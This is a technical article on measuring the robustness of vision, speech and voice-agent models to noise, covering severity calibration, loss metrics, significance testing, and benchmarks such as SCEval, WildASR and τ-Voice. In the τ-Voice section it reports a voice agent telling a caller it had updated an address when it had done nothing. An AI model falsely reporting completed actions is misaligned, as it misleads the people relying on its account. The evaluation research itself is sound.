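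MulTypo and SCEval do not base their text noise levels on counts of mistakes in real typing or scanned documents. Errors in 10% of words are plausible for a hurried message, and at that rate MulTypo's errors affected a model about as much as real mistakes from Wikipedia did. At 70%, a 20-word message would contain 14 errors, and few people would send it. A tester with permission to use real messages could estimate a realistic rate for one product by counting the mistakes in a few thousand words.

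### Why "severity 3" means different things

Severity numbers rank versions of the same operator, but they don't show how different operators compare. At severity 50, the third of SCEval's four levels, the operators delete half the words of a question, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 65 to a picture, or silence half of a sound clip. These changes are not necessarily equally harmful. Even among the picture operators, the effects at severity 70 varied widely: people could not interpret 83% of the pictures with covered areas, compared with 1.4% of those with reduced resolution.

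A milder version of a corruption can harm a model more than a stronger one. *VLM-RobustBench* found this in 30% of cases on MMBench, its more visual test, and in 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these reversals are probably due to chance, since most mild corruptions lower the score by less than a point and a few changed answers can reverse the order.

Human accuracy could put text, pictures and sound on one scale. For each operator, the tester would measure people's accuracy at several strengths and pick the strengths at which they lose the same number of points. Kang and colleagues did not set their levels this way, but they did test people on samples of the damaged items. People answered 96.7% of the clean items correctly. These are the results for the most harmful corruption of each input:

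| | Text | Pictures | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 90.5% | 87.3% | 89.6% |
| Items whose original answer still held | 94.7% | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| People's drop on those items, in points | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Models' drop on those items, in points | 10.7 | 11.0 | 7.0 |

People lost 6 to 9 points overall but only about 2 on items whose original answer still held, so much of their apparent loss came from items that the corruption had changed or made impossible to answer. The models lost far more than people on the valid items, which shows a real weakness in how they handle all three types of input.

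Both the models and people lost the fewest points with damaged sound. For each point people lost, the models lost 5.9 with text, 5.0 with pictures and 4.7 with sound, so most of the gap between pictures and sound disappears when model losses are measured against human ones. These ratios are uncertain because the human drops, 1.5 to 2.2 points, amount to only a handful of answers. A test that uses human accuracy as its scale needs many more answers and stronger damage, enough to lower human accuracy by perhaps 5 or 10 points.

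### The bias from removing unreadable items

Kang and colleagues' annotators kept 95.6% of the damaged pictures, videos and sound clips at severity 10, 87.1% at 30, 75.3% at 50 and 63.9% at 70, and rejected the rest as unreadable. Four operators account for most of the losses:

| Rejected items | Severity 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered areas | 7.8% | 32.7% | 64.9% | 82.7% |
| Muted sound | 6.0% | 18.8% | 35.4% | 55.6% |
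| Darkening | 3.2% | 7.2% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Removed sound | 5.9% | 16.8% | 31.5% | 47.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The items that annotators keep after heavy damage tend to be easy ones, such as a bright picture with one large object. Suppose a test has 60 easy pictures, on which a model scores 90%, and 40 hard ones, on which it scores 60%. Its clean score is 78%. Darkening the pictures lowers its accuracy by five points on both kinds, but annotators reject 20 of the easy pictures and 30 of the hard ones. The model now scores 85% on the remaining 40 easy pictures and 55% on the remaining 10 hard ones. Its average is 79%, one point higher than its clean score, even though it got worse on both kinds.

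Recalculating the clean score on the remaining items fixes this. In this example, the recalculated score is 84%, and the five-point difference reappears. Kang and colleagues recommend this comparison in their appendix, but in their main table they subtract every result from the same clean score on all 273 items.

Filtering may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on heavily darkened pictures (84.9%) than on clean ones (84.2%). But it cannot explain why the same model scored 86.2% with heavily clipped sound, because annotators rejected fewer than 5% of those clips. That two-point gain amounts to five or six items and could easily be chance.

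Keeping every item creates the opposite bias, because the score then counts impossible questions as failures of the model. Testers can report the score on all items, along with the score on the readable items and their score without noise.

### Why do two suites disagree about Gaussian noise?

*VLM-RobustBench* found Gaussian noise fairly harmless, while in SCEval it was the most damaging picture operator. The suites differ in several ways that could matter:

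| | *VLM-RobustBench* | SCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 0–1 scale | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
| Material | single pictures | pictures or up to eight video frames, with sound |
| Points lost without the picture | 46.7 (MMBench) | 12.6 |
| Models in the averages | nine open vision-language models | 14 omni-modal models, six of them Geminis |

Noise strength is the most convincing explanation for the difference between the two suites' results. SCEval's mildest noise is as strong as the middle level in *VLM-RobustBench*, and its strongest has about 12 times the power of *VLM-RobustBench*'s strongest. Kang and colleagues report that the models' losses grew faster above severity 30, which corresponds to 0.16 on the 0–1 scale. *VLM-RobustBench* stops at 0.10, below the range where SCEval found most of the harm.

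The shot noise results in *VLM-RobustBench* support this. At its highest level, the noise produces a typical error of about 0.32 on a mid-grey pixel, close to SCEval's 0.35, and it lowered the model families' MMBench scores by 5 to 13 points. SCEval's average loss of 11.4 points falls within that range.

Picture size could widen or narrow the gap, because shrinking a large picture averages out much of its noise. Neither suite lists picture sizes alongside its noise settings, so readers can't calculate how much noise reached the models.

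The difference in tasks makes SCEval's result more surprising. Its models lost only 12.6 points on average without a picture, so the heaviest noise removed about nine tenths of the picture's benefit. On MMBench, strong shot noise removed roughly a tenth to a third of the benefit. SCEval's questions about social situations may depend on small details, such as facial expressions, that noise easily hides. The unexplained differences between SCEval's test conditions could also have distorted the comparison.

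The choice of models probably matters less, because SCEval's proprietary and open models lost almost the same amount and both suites include Qwen3-generation models.

Which operator ranks worst also depends on which others are tested. Upsampling, elastic distortion and glass blur did the most damage in *VLM-RobustBench*, and SCEval includes none of them. To check whether noise strength explains the disagreement, a tester could run the same models on the same pictures, at a fixed size, with noise from 0.02 to 0.35. If it does, the losses should stay small up to about 0.10 and then climb.

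### Choosing levels for a voice-and-image assistant

Suppose a company wants to test a phone assistant that answers spoken questions about photographs, such as "How many apples are in the bowl?" People will use it at home, in cafés and in the street. The tester has 300 questions and could choose the levels like this:

1. Take the sound levels from daily life: 10 dB for a home, 4 dB for a café and −2 dB for a street. Mix in household noise, babble and traffic respectively. Make new recordings, so that no model can have trained on them, and play the noise to the speakers through headphones so that they talk as people do in noisy places.
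2. Choose trial levels for the image noise, for example standard deviations of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35 on the 0–1 scale. Add the noise before any resizing, as a camera does.
3. Test people on the clean items and on each of the seven damaged versions. If they answer about 90% correctly, it takes roughly 385 answers per version to measure their accuracy to within three points. That makes 3,080 answers. Each person should get only one version of a question, so the pilot needs at least 11 people, and preferably many more because listeners differ so much.
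4. Pair the sound and image levels that cost people about the same.

The pilot might give these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Level | Sound | People's accuracy | Image noise | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no added noise | 97% | none | 97% |
| Everyday | 10 dB | 96% | 0.10 | 96% |
| Hard | 4 dB | 92% | 0.20 | 93% |
| Limit | −2 dB | 78% | 0.35 | 80% |

In this example, image noise of 0.05 did not lower people's scores, so the tester drops it. The "hard" level now lowers people's scores by four or five points for both sound and pictures. If the assistant loses 6 points at 4 dB and 15 with image noise of 0.20, its vision is the weaker part. Without the pilot, the larger loss on images could mean that the image noise was harsher.

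Four sound levels and four image levels give 16 combinations. With three random versions of each damaged combination, the assistant must answer 13,800 questions. The tester should fix the levels before running the test, so that a disappointing score cannot influence the choice.

The everyday and hard levels can go into a single average, weighted by how often people use the assistant in each place. The limit level needs a separate score, because the noise has removed the information needed to answer some of its questions. If most people in the pilot could not answer a question at that level, the assistant should get credit for asking the user to repeat the question or take another photograph.

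## How is the loss measured, and when is it real?

A noise test produces one score on clean items and another on damaged ones. Testers can combine the two in several reasonable ways, which can rank models differently. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly with clean photographs and 75% with noisy ones, while model B scores 60% and 48%.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
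| Absolute drop | clean − noisy | 15 points | 12 points | B |
| Relative drop | (clean − noisy) ÷ clean | 16.7% | 20% | A |
| Growth in errors | noisy errors ÷ clean errors | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | B |
| Noisy score | noisy | 75% | 48% | A |

Someone choosing a model for noisy photographs mostly needs the noisy score, and A is far ahead on it. The absolute drop gives the number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions, but it makes weak models look better because they have few points to lose. The relative drop accounts for this, but it exaggerates tiny changes when scores are very low. For example, a fall from 4% to 3% is a relative drop of 25%. Growth in errors exaggerates tiny changes when scores are very high, so a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the errors.

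### Averages over many corruptions

ImageNet-C combines 75 noisy scores into one number, the mean corruption error (mCE). For each type of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a model's errors with those of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier:

corruption error = model's error rates summed over five severities ÷ AlexNet's error rates summed over the same severities

The mCE averages the results for the 15 types, with AlexNet as the baseline at 100%. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean pictures. The relative mCE subtracts each model's clean error rate before dividing. ResNet-50 then scores 105.0%, so corruption added slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet.

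*VLM-RobustBench* calculates mean corruption error (mCE) relative to the least accurate model on each test instead of AlexNet. On MMBench, that model is Gemma 3 12B. Qwen3-VL-30B makes 63% as many errors as Gemma on clean images, and its mCE is 62.9%. Five of the eight models other than Gemma, including Qwen3-VL-30B, have an mCE within 1.5 points of their own clean-image error ratio to Gemma. On MMBench, mCE therefore mostly duplicates clean accuracy.

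The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. InternVL3.5's 8-billion-parameter model has a better mean corruption error (mCE) than the 14-billion one (81.2% against 92.0%, where lower is better), but it lost more points on average (about 3.3 against 2.7, calculated from other published figures). The smaller model was still more accurate on damaged pictures because it scored higher on clean ones.

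For speech, Shah and colleagues measure the loss as WER degradation, which is the word error rate (WER) on noisy speech minus the WER on clean speech. Before averaging over many kinds of damage, they divide each degradation by an estimate of how much worse the recording sounds, so errors on mildly damaged speech count for more. Canary had a lower WER than Whisper large-v2 on clean English (6.0% against 8.0%) but a higher average degradation after this adjustment (17.5 against 13.0).

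Very little of the gap between Canary and Whisper came from noise. With environmental noise, the adjusted figures were 4.4 for Canary and 3.1 for Whisper, and with white noise Canary did slightly better. Most of the gap came from echoes, special effects, audio processing and recordings of social gatherings.

A single category can also dominate an average. In Spanish, Canary's average was 120.3 and Whisper's was 11.9. Canary's WER rose by 205 points on accented speech, and the adjustment for sound quality raised this to 700. Without accented speech, Canary's average would be about 24.

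Two other measures capture bad cases that an average can hide. The worst-case drop is the largest drop in any condition. The severe-failure rate in *VLM-RobustBench* is the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean score. For InternVL3.5-4B on MMBench, this was 13 of 133 conditions, or 9.8%.

The severe-failure rate depends heavily on its threshold. Gemma's rate was 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro. Its clean score on MMMU-Pro was only 33.0%, so a loss of 3.3 points, or about 18 questions, counted as severe. With a fixed threshold of ten points, Gemma had nine severe failures on MMBench and none on MMMU-Pro.

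### Agreement with the clean output

Some tasks, such as captioning, have no single correct answer, so testers can check whether a model's output stays the same when the input gets worse. In MMCBench, Zhang and colleagues use neural networks to turn outputs into lists of numbers, then calculate how similar the lists are. They multiply each similarity by 100 and add up the results for all corruption types, so the maximum score for the 29 image corruptions is 2,900.

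There are two ways to measure how much damaging a picture affects a model's caption. One compares the caption of the damaged picture with the caption of the clean picture. A model that describes every picture as "a photo of some things" would get a perfect score, because its caption never changes. The other compares the caption of the damaged picture with the clean picture itself. This avoids the problem, but it depends on how well the scoring network matches pictures to text.

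Both ways of measuring the loss penalise a model for declining to answer, even though that may be the best response to an unreadable picture. MiniGPT-v2 came last among the captioning models, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to avoid captioning corrupted images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured consistency, using sequences of pictures that change slightly from one frame to the next. Their flip probability is the chance that the model's top answer changes between neighbouring frames. For ResNet-18, it was 15.6% when the picture gradually changed size. A model can give stable answers without being accurate. VGG networks, an older design, made more errors than ResNets on corrupted pictures, but their answers on these sequences were at least as stable.

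If the correct answers are known, it helps to count changes in both directions:

drop = share of answers that go from right to wrong − share that go from wrong to right

When *VLM-RobustBench* turned the MMMU-Pro pictures upside down, 8.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.1% went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, even though 12.4% of answers had switched between right and wrong.

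### Guessing and language priors

Random guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. Model B's fall from 60% to 48% would then mean that the share it can answer without guessing fell from 47% to 31%. That is a relative drop of about a third, compared with a fifth for the raw score.

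Models can also do better than random guessing without seeing the picture, by relying on language priors. These are expectations learned from text, such as how many apples a fruit bowl usually holds. In SCEval, the 14 models scored between 28% and 38% when given only the question and the answer options.

*VLM-RobustBench* allows for both effects by testing each model without the pictures:

visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture

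relative corruption error = drop ÷ visual gain × 100%

If noise removes 100% of the visual gain, the model scores no higher with the damaged picture than with no picture. Suppose model A scores 60% without pictures and 90% with clean ones, while model B scores 30% and 60%. Both have a visual gain of 30 points. Noise removes half of A's gain and 40% of B's, lowering A's score to 75% and B's to 48%. B looks more robust by share of visual gain lost, although A's score had the smaller relative drop (17% against 20%).

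These results are for Qwen3-VL-4B under the most harmful corruption on each test. The scores without images and with corrupted images are calculated from the published figures.

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Damaged pictures | 62.1% | 24.1% |
| No pictures | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Drop | 26.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Visual gain | 48.2 points | 7.1 points |
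| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

The absolute drop was far larger on MMBench, but the relative corruption error was higher on MMMU-Pro, where the model lost all it had gained from the images.

*VLM-RobustBench* describes corruptions with a relative corruption error above 100% as "truly adversarial", meaning that the model would do better without the picture. The evidence for this is very thin. On 532 questions, the difference between a 7.4-point drop from corruption and a 7.1-point gain from having the pictures is one or two answers. If removing the pictures switched a fifth of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 11 points. Relative corruption error is therefore useful when a model depends heavily on the pictures but unreliable when it hardly uses them.

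### Testing whether a drop is real

Even a harmless corruption will change some answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating the test items as a random sample of all the questions that could have been on the test, so that a tester can judge whether a drop is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose a test has 273 items, like SCEval. Under noise, 30 answers go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right.

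1. The drop is (30 − 12) ÷ 273 = 6.6 points.
2. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in this drop, is √(30 + 12 − (30 − 12)² ÷ 273) ÷ 273 = 2.3 points.
3. The 95% confidence interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.0 to 11.2 points.
4. McNemar's statistic is (30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 7.7. If noise were equally likely to change an answer in either direction, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 7.7 or more about 0.5% of the time.

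So the drop is probably real, but the data are compatible with losses as different as 2 and 11 points.

Suppose the tester ignored the pairing and treated the clean and noisy scores as results from two unrelated sets of questions. If the model got 218 clean items right (79.9%) and 200 noisy ones (73.3%), the standard error of each score would be √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. That gives 2.4 points for the clean score and 2.7 for the noisy one. The standard error of the difference would be √(2.4² + 2.7²) = 3.6 points, and the confidence interval would run from −0.5 to 13.7 points. Because this interval includes zero, the same drop would no longer be statistically significant. To match the precision of the paired test, the tester would need about 650 items in each set.

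A non-significant drop does not show that a model is robust, because the test may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets limits in advance on how large a change can be and still count as no real change. For example, a tester might decide that a drop below 2 points does not matter, and call a model robust only if the whole confidence interval is below 2. If answers changed as often as in the example above, this test would take about 1,500 items even when the measured drop was zero.

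### When items are related

These formulas assume that the items are independent. Those in MGSM are not, because it has the same maths problems in many languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in French will probably fail in German too. When Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models, allowing for such groups made them 1.9 times as large on MGSM and three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

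Noise tests create groups of related answers. Three noisy versions of each of 273 photographs give 819 answers but only 273 independent items. The tester should average the three results for each photograph, then calculate the standard error from the 273 averages.

Kang and colleagues use a paired bootstrap for this. They average the scores across the versions of each item, draw a new set of items at random from the original set (so some appear more than once and others not at all), and recalculate the drop. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the drops gives the confidence interval.

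Kang and colleagues' method is sound, but the published intervals for their main comparisons look wrong. All four extend exactly 1.00 point on either side of the estimate, which would be very unlikely in real data. One also conflicts with its significance test. The interval for the difference between Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's results with its most harmful combination of corruptions and with its most harmful single corruption runs from −0.27 to 1.73. That range includes zero, but the corrected p-value of 0.034 is significant. Kang and colleagues treat unreadable answers differently in the two calculations, which might explain the conflict but not the identical widths.

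### Random versions and repeated runs

When an operator involves chance, other testers can reproduce the same damage by using the same random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but the result still depends partly on chance. *VLM-RobustBench* uses one random version of each damaged picture and argues that, because the seed is fixed, cases where mild damage did more harm than strong damage reflect the models' true behaviour. That doesn't follow, because with another seed the damage could have covered a different part of the picture and changed the result.

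Kang and colleagues report both the average score over their random versions and the score on the worst one. Among the most harmful conditions for four models, the worst version scored 1.4 to 2.6 points below the average. Testing more versions tends to lower the worst score, which makes a model look more fragile. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of ten is 1.54 below it.

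Many models choose each word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. *evalci* (2026), a program for analysing such tests, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A simple check is to run the clean items twice. If the second run scores 3 points lower than the first, a 3-point drop under noise is weak evidence that the noise hurt performance.

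Asking each question several times reduces this randomness. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two sources of variance and finds that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

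Miller advises against making a model less random just to get a steadier score, because this can change its behaviour and its average accuracy. The tester would then be measuring a version of the model that people don't use.

### Many comparisons

If none of the corruptions in a suite with 133 conditions had any effect, about seven conditions would still appear significant at the usual 5% level.

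Kang and colleagues use Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ m, the next below 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on until one fails. The 6.6-point drop in the example has a p-value of about 0.005, which is convincing for a single planned comparison. But if that were the smallest of 29 p-values, one for each of SCEval's combinations of damage, it would fail because it would have to be below 0.0017.

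The worst-case drop has the same weakness, because it is the largest of many drops. At the highest strength on MMMU-Pro, about 7% of answers in *VLM-RobustBench* changed between right and wrong, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points. With that much random variation, the largest of 133 drops would be roughly 3 points even if every corruption were harmless. Repeating the worst condition with new items or new random versions of the corruption would give a fairer estimate of its effect.

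### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

Most tests use a program to find the chosen option in the model's reply. SCEval asks for the answer in JSON, a structured text format. If a model asked to count the apples in a noisy picture instead writes "Probably three, but the picture is very grainy", the program may find no answer, even if three is correct. The score then falls because the noise changed the format of the reply, although the model still understood the picture.

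A model's score can change depending on how testers count replies that the program can't read. Suppose a model gets 200 of 273 items right and gives 13 unreadable replies. Its score is 73.3% if those replies count as wrong and 76.9% if the tester leaves them out. Leaving them out can also make a model look better when it fails to answer hard questions.

Kang and colleagues leave unusable answers out of the accuracy scores but count them as wrong in significance tests. They also sort them by cause, which is useful because a network error isn't evidence about the model. With two damaged inputs, OLA-7B gave no usable answer on 19 of 273 items. The published breakdown lists seven replies in the wrong format, five network or software errors, two empty replies and one refusal, which leaves four unexplained.

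The required answer format can affect a model's score as much as the damage does. On a mixture of clean and heavily damaged items, OmniVinci-9B scored 67.2% with the JSON format, 71.1% when it reasoned step by step first, and 63.2% when it answered freely. That 7.9-point range is slightly larger than the 7.7 points the model lost on average when several inputs were damaged. A tester can check for formatting failures by having people read a sample of the rejected replies from both the clean and the noisy runs.

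### What to report

The appendix to *VLM-RobustBench* is a good model for most of what another laboratory needs. It gives the random seeds, the number of questions, the prompts, the limits on output length and the settings of every graded operator. A full report of a noise test should state:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, the prompt, and settings such as reasoning effort, randomness and maximum output length
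- which items the tester used, how many there were, which ones are related, and how many the tester removed after damaging them
- the code or formula for each operator, with its strength in physical units where possible
- for text, whether the typo rate counts words or characters; for images, the picture size and whether the noise came before or after resizing; for sound, whether the SNR covers the whole clip or only the speech
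- the random seeds and the number of versions of each item
- the clean and damaged scores on the same items, and the score without the damaged input
- the number of answers that changed in each direction, with a confidence interval for the drop
- how the program reads answers, how many it could not read in each condition, and how the tester counted them
- every comparison the tester made, including those that showed nothing, and any correction for their number

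For the 273-item example, the result could read: "Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 73.3%, a drop of 6.6 points (95% interval 2.0 to 11.2); 30 answers became wrong and 12 became right." Publishing the model's answers to the clean and damaged versions of every item is better, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

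## Do noise tests predict failures in real use?

Noise tests are only a rough guide to failures in real use. They can show that a certain kind of corrupted input makes a model fail, but they are much worse at showing how often it will fail for users.

Noise tests may not predict failures in real use because the noise in a test may differ from the noise people meet. A model can also misrecognize a word and still complete the task, or recognize every word and fail. Training on the test's own noise, or on the benchmark itself, can raise a model's score without making it more robust in general.

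### Does artificial noise resemble the real thing?

Image researchers doubted early on that noise tests predict failures in real use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that a classifier's robustness to artificial changes at most weakly predicted its robustness to natural shifts, which are differences between sets of unedited photographs. Training on more diverse pictures was the only remedy that helped with several natural shifts.

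A year later, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) argued that the choice of corruptions matters. Its selected sets predicted natural robustness better than the existing suites did. The 2020 result is also less surprising because many natural shifts don't involve noise. For example, a classifier may misidentify a chair photographed from an odd angle, and a test with grainy pictures can't reveal that. The 2020 result therefore does not show that Gaussian noise is a poor imitation of camera grain.

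Both papers tested image classifiers, which learn from far less varied images than vision-language models do. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions and suggests this may be because their training data already contains many damaged images. The paper did not test this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with the finding that diverse training data helps.

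For sound, the best evidence that simulation works comes from Saini and colleagues, who compared measured and simulated acoustics in an office. They measured how the room changes a sound on its way to the microphone, with bare brick walls, with furniture and with sound-absorbing panels. Average error rates were close, and individual systems' error rates ranged from 2.5 points lower to 2.8 points higher with the measured acoustics. But the comparison covers only one room, and the researchers applied both sets of acoustics to the same clean recordings instead of recording speech in the room. Most of the researchers also work for Treble Technologies, which makes acoustic simulation software.

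Simulated voices are a less convincing substitute for real recordings than simulated rooms are. WildASR, which Tay and colleagues published in March 2026, uses real human speech in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but adds echoes, clipping and other acoustic damage with software. To check whether real speech was necessary, the researchers had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts of their English recordings of children. Whisper Large V3 got 3.7% of the words wrong with the synthetic voices and 21.7% with the real children. The synthetic voices copied the children's pitch but not their hesitations or unsteady pronunciation.

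WildASR also shows how much can go wrong without any added noise. These are the word error rates of its seven recognisers in English:

| Speech | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers aged 50 and over | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| Non-native accents | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Sentences cut off partway | 10.6% | 38.1% |
| Children | 18.2% | 29.4% |
| Fewer than six words | 38.7% | 73.9% |

Short replies inflate the word error rate in the last row, because one wrong word in a two-word reply gives a rate of 50%. Still, people who transcribed samples from the benchmark averaged only 4.7% errors, so most of the speech is intelligible.

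A good result in one row is weak evidence about the others. Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest errors on children's speech and the most on short utterances. The wording of the prompt can also matter. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to transcribe Chinese children's speech using ten differently worded prompts, the error rates had a standard deviation of 46 points. In English, the standard deviation was at most 0.6 points.

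A speech recogniser can make more errors on ordinary conversation than on talks with added noise. Jain and colleagues trained a recogniser on LRS3, a collection of recorded talks, and tested it with sound alone. Its word error rate was 3.0% on other talks from the collection, 8.4% on those talks with babble added at 10 dB, and 26.6% on natural video calls with no added noise. Some of that increase may come from errors in the reference transcripts of the calls, which another speech recogniser produced. But a test that only added babble to rehearsed talks would have badly underestimated the errors on real calls.

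MulTypo's typing errors look natural and, at low rates, do about as much harm as real mistakes from Wikipedia. This isn't enough to show that they predict failures in real use, because Wikipedia's editors probably write more carefully than someone typing a question on a phone. A more direct test would have people correct real user messages, then compare the model's answers to the original and corrected versions.

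### When does a wrong word become a failed task?

The same word error rate can lead to different outcomes in real use. Suppose someone tells a voice assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street, and noise makes it transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty". If the assistant places the order at once, the package goes to the wrong house. If it first asks the user to repeat the number, the user has one more question to answer, but the package goes to the right house.

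This example comes from Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, who use it to explain TRACE, a method for testing voice agents. Its five steps are:

1. Task: define the goal and the forbidden actions. Here the goal is one active order for 15 Oak Street. The agent must not guess the number or place a wrong order, even if it cancels the order later.
2. Recording: choose a recording of the request and mark where "fifteen" begins and ends.
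3. Acoustics: make a damaged copy and work out what information it still contains. If the number is still audible, the agent should get it right. If not, the agent should ask.
4. Comparison: give the original and the copy to the same agent in separate, fresh conversations.
5. Effects: count the completed tasks, forbidden actions, successful recoveries and extra turns for the user.

In the worked example, the tester replaces "fifteen" with silence instead of covering it with noise, so the agent has to ask. Ivry and colleagues then imagine ten recordings. All the figures in this table are hypothetical:

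| | Original | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order at the end | 10 | 8 |
| Forbidden action along the way | 1 | 2 |
| Correct order and no forbidden action | 9 | 6 |
| Extra user turns per conversation | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With the original recordings, one agent places an order to the wrong address, then cancels and replaces it after the user complains. The agent reaches the goal, but the task does not count as a success. With the number removed, two agents guess "fifteen" without asking and happen to be right. Ivry and colleagues count these as failures too, because an agent with the same habit would send the next package to the wrong house. In the other two failures, the user gives up when asked for the number.

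Checking only the final result may be enough for a parcel that the agent can cancel in time, but it is not enough for a bank transfer or a deleted file. The worked example is easier than real use in one respect, because it adds no noise to the user's reply to the question. Someone calling from a noisy street would have to repeat the number over the same noise.

### What happened when voice agents tried whole tasks

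*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) tests voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. A language model plays the caller, a speech synthesiser speaks its lines, and software adds the sounds of a real phone call. The agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and gives the caller the required information.

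GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of the tasks in writing. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31%, 49% and 51% with clean audio, and 26%, 35% and 38% with realistic audio, which combined noise, accents and interruptions.

Most of the gap between text and voice was there before the researchers added any noise, and much of it may have little to do with hearing. The text score comes from a different model, which has no time limit on its reasoning. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning phase, completed 54% of the tasks in writing, only three points more than the best voice agent with clean audio. The "clean" calls also went through telephone compression. In WildASR, the same compression raised the average word error rate on read English from 4.1% to 10.4%, though it hardly affected English conversations.

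To separate the causes, Ray and colleagues added one factor at a time to the 114 retail tasks. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| Noise only | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| Accents only | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Turn-taking only | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| All of these | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

"Noise" covers background sounds, sudden sounds such as a dog barking, muffled speech and missing pieces of audio. "Turn-taking" covers interruptions, coughs, murmurs such as "mm-hmm", and remarks to someone else in the room. Noise lowered scores the least, by about 4 points on average, compared with 7 for turn-taking and 10 for accents.

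The average effect of noise is too small to be sure of, because four points is fewer than five tasks out of 114. When the researchers pooled two runs, OpenAI's clean score was 68% instead of 71%, so the second run probably scored about 65%. Two identical runs would then differ by about six points, which is more than the average effect of noise. The four points that xAI's agent gained from interruptions are probably due to chance as well. The combined loss is much better established, since the drop from clean to realistic audio over the two runs was statistically significant for all three agents.

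Two people then examined failed calls to find the first serious mistake. They looked at 48 failures on tasks that most of the agents completed with clean audio but not with realistic audio. The agent was at fault in 43:

- It misheard something in 16 calls.
- It made a reasoning error in another 16.
- It made something up in six. In one of the calls the researchers examined, an agent told the caller that it had updated a shipping address when it had done nothing.
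- It stopped responding in four and ran out of time in one.

A transcription test would catch misheard words but not the other failures. It would also give too little weight to the words that matter most, names and email addresses. Agents often misheard these even when callers spelled them out, and without them could not confirm the caller's identity or do anything else.

Voice agents improved quickly after this test. *τ-voice*, a later post by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model of August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model of April 2026. The 67% is probably for realistic audio, since the post calls it a 29-point jump and the previous best with realistic audio was 38%. Sierra credits the jump to the new model's ability to reason while handling speech directly. This suggests that many of the earlier failures in noisy calls were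 due to poor reasoning. The one-factor results describe the older agents and may not apply to the new one.

### A coffee shop and a French accent

*EVA-Bench*, a similar test that Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues published in May 2026, separates the causes more carefully. They point out that τ-Voice changes the caller's personality along with the accent, so its accent results may partly reflect a different way of talking. EVA-Bench changes one at a time. It also checks the simulated caller and repeats the conversation if the caller made a mistake, which happened in 12% of trials. In τ-Voice, the simulated caller caused 14 of the 91 failures that the researchers examined.

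The study compares 12 systems. Seven are cascades, which turn speech into text, pass the text to a language model and turn its reply back into speech. Three are speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce sound directly, and two combine features of both. Each system handled 90 scenarios three times with coffee-shop noise, with a French accent, and with both. These are the average changes in task completion, in percentage points:

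| | Cascades | Speech-to-speech models |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee-shop noise | −10 | −4 |
| French accent | −10 | no significant drop |
| Both | −19 | within 5 |

For the cascades, the two losses almost exactly add up. Cascades are probably weak because the language model receives only the transcript, so it cannot check the audio when a booking code looks wrong. Across the seven cascades, the share of names, dates and codes that a system transcribed correctly correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks it completed. This correlation is strong, but it comes from only seven systems, and the better recognisers may also have been paired with better language models. Some cascades were much more robust than others, so the design alone does not determine the result.

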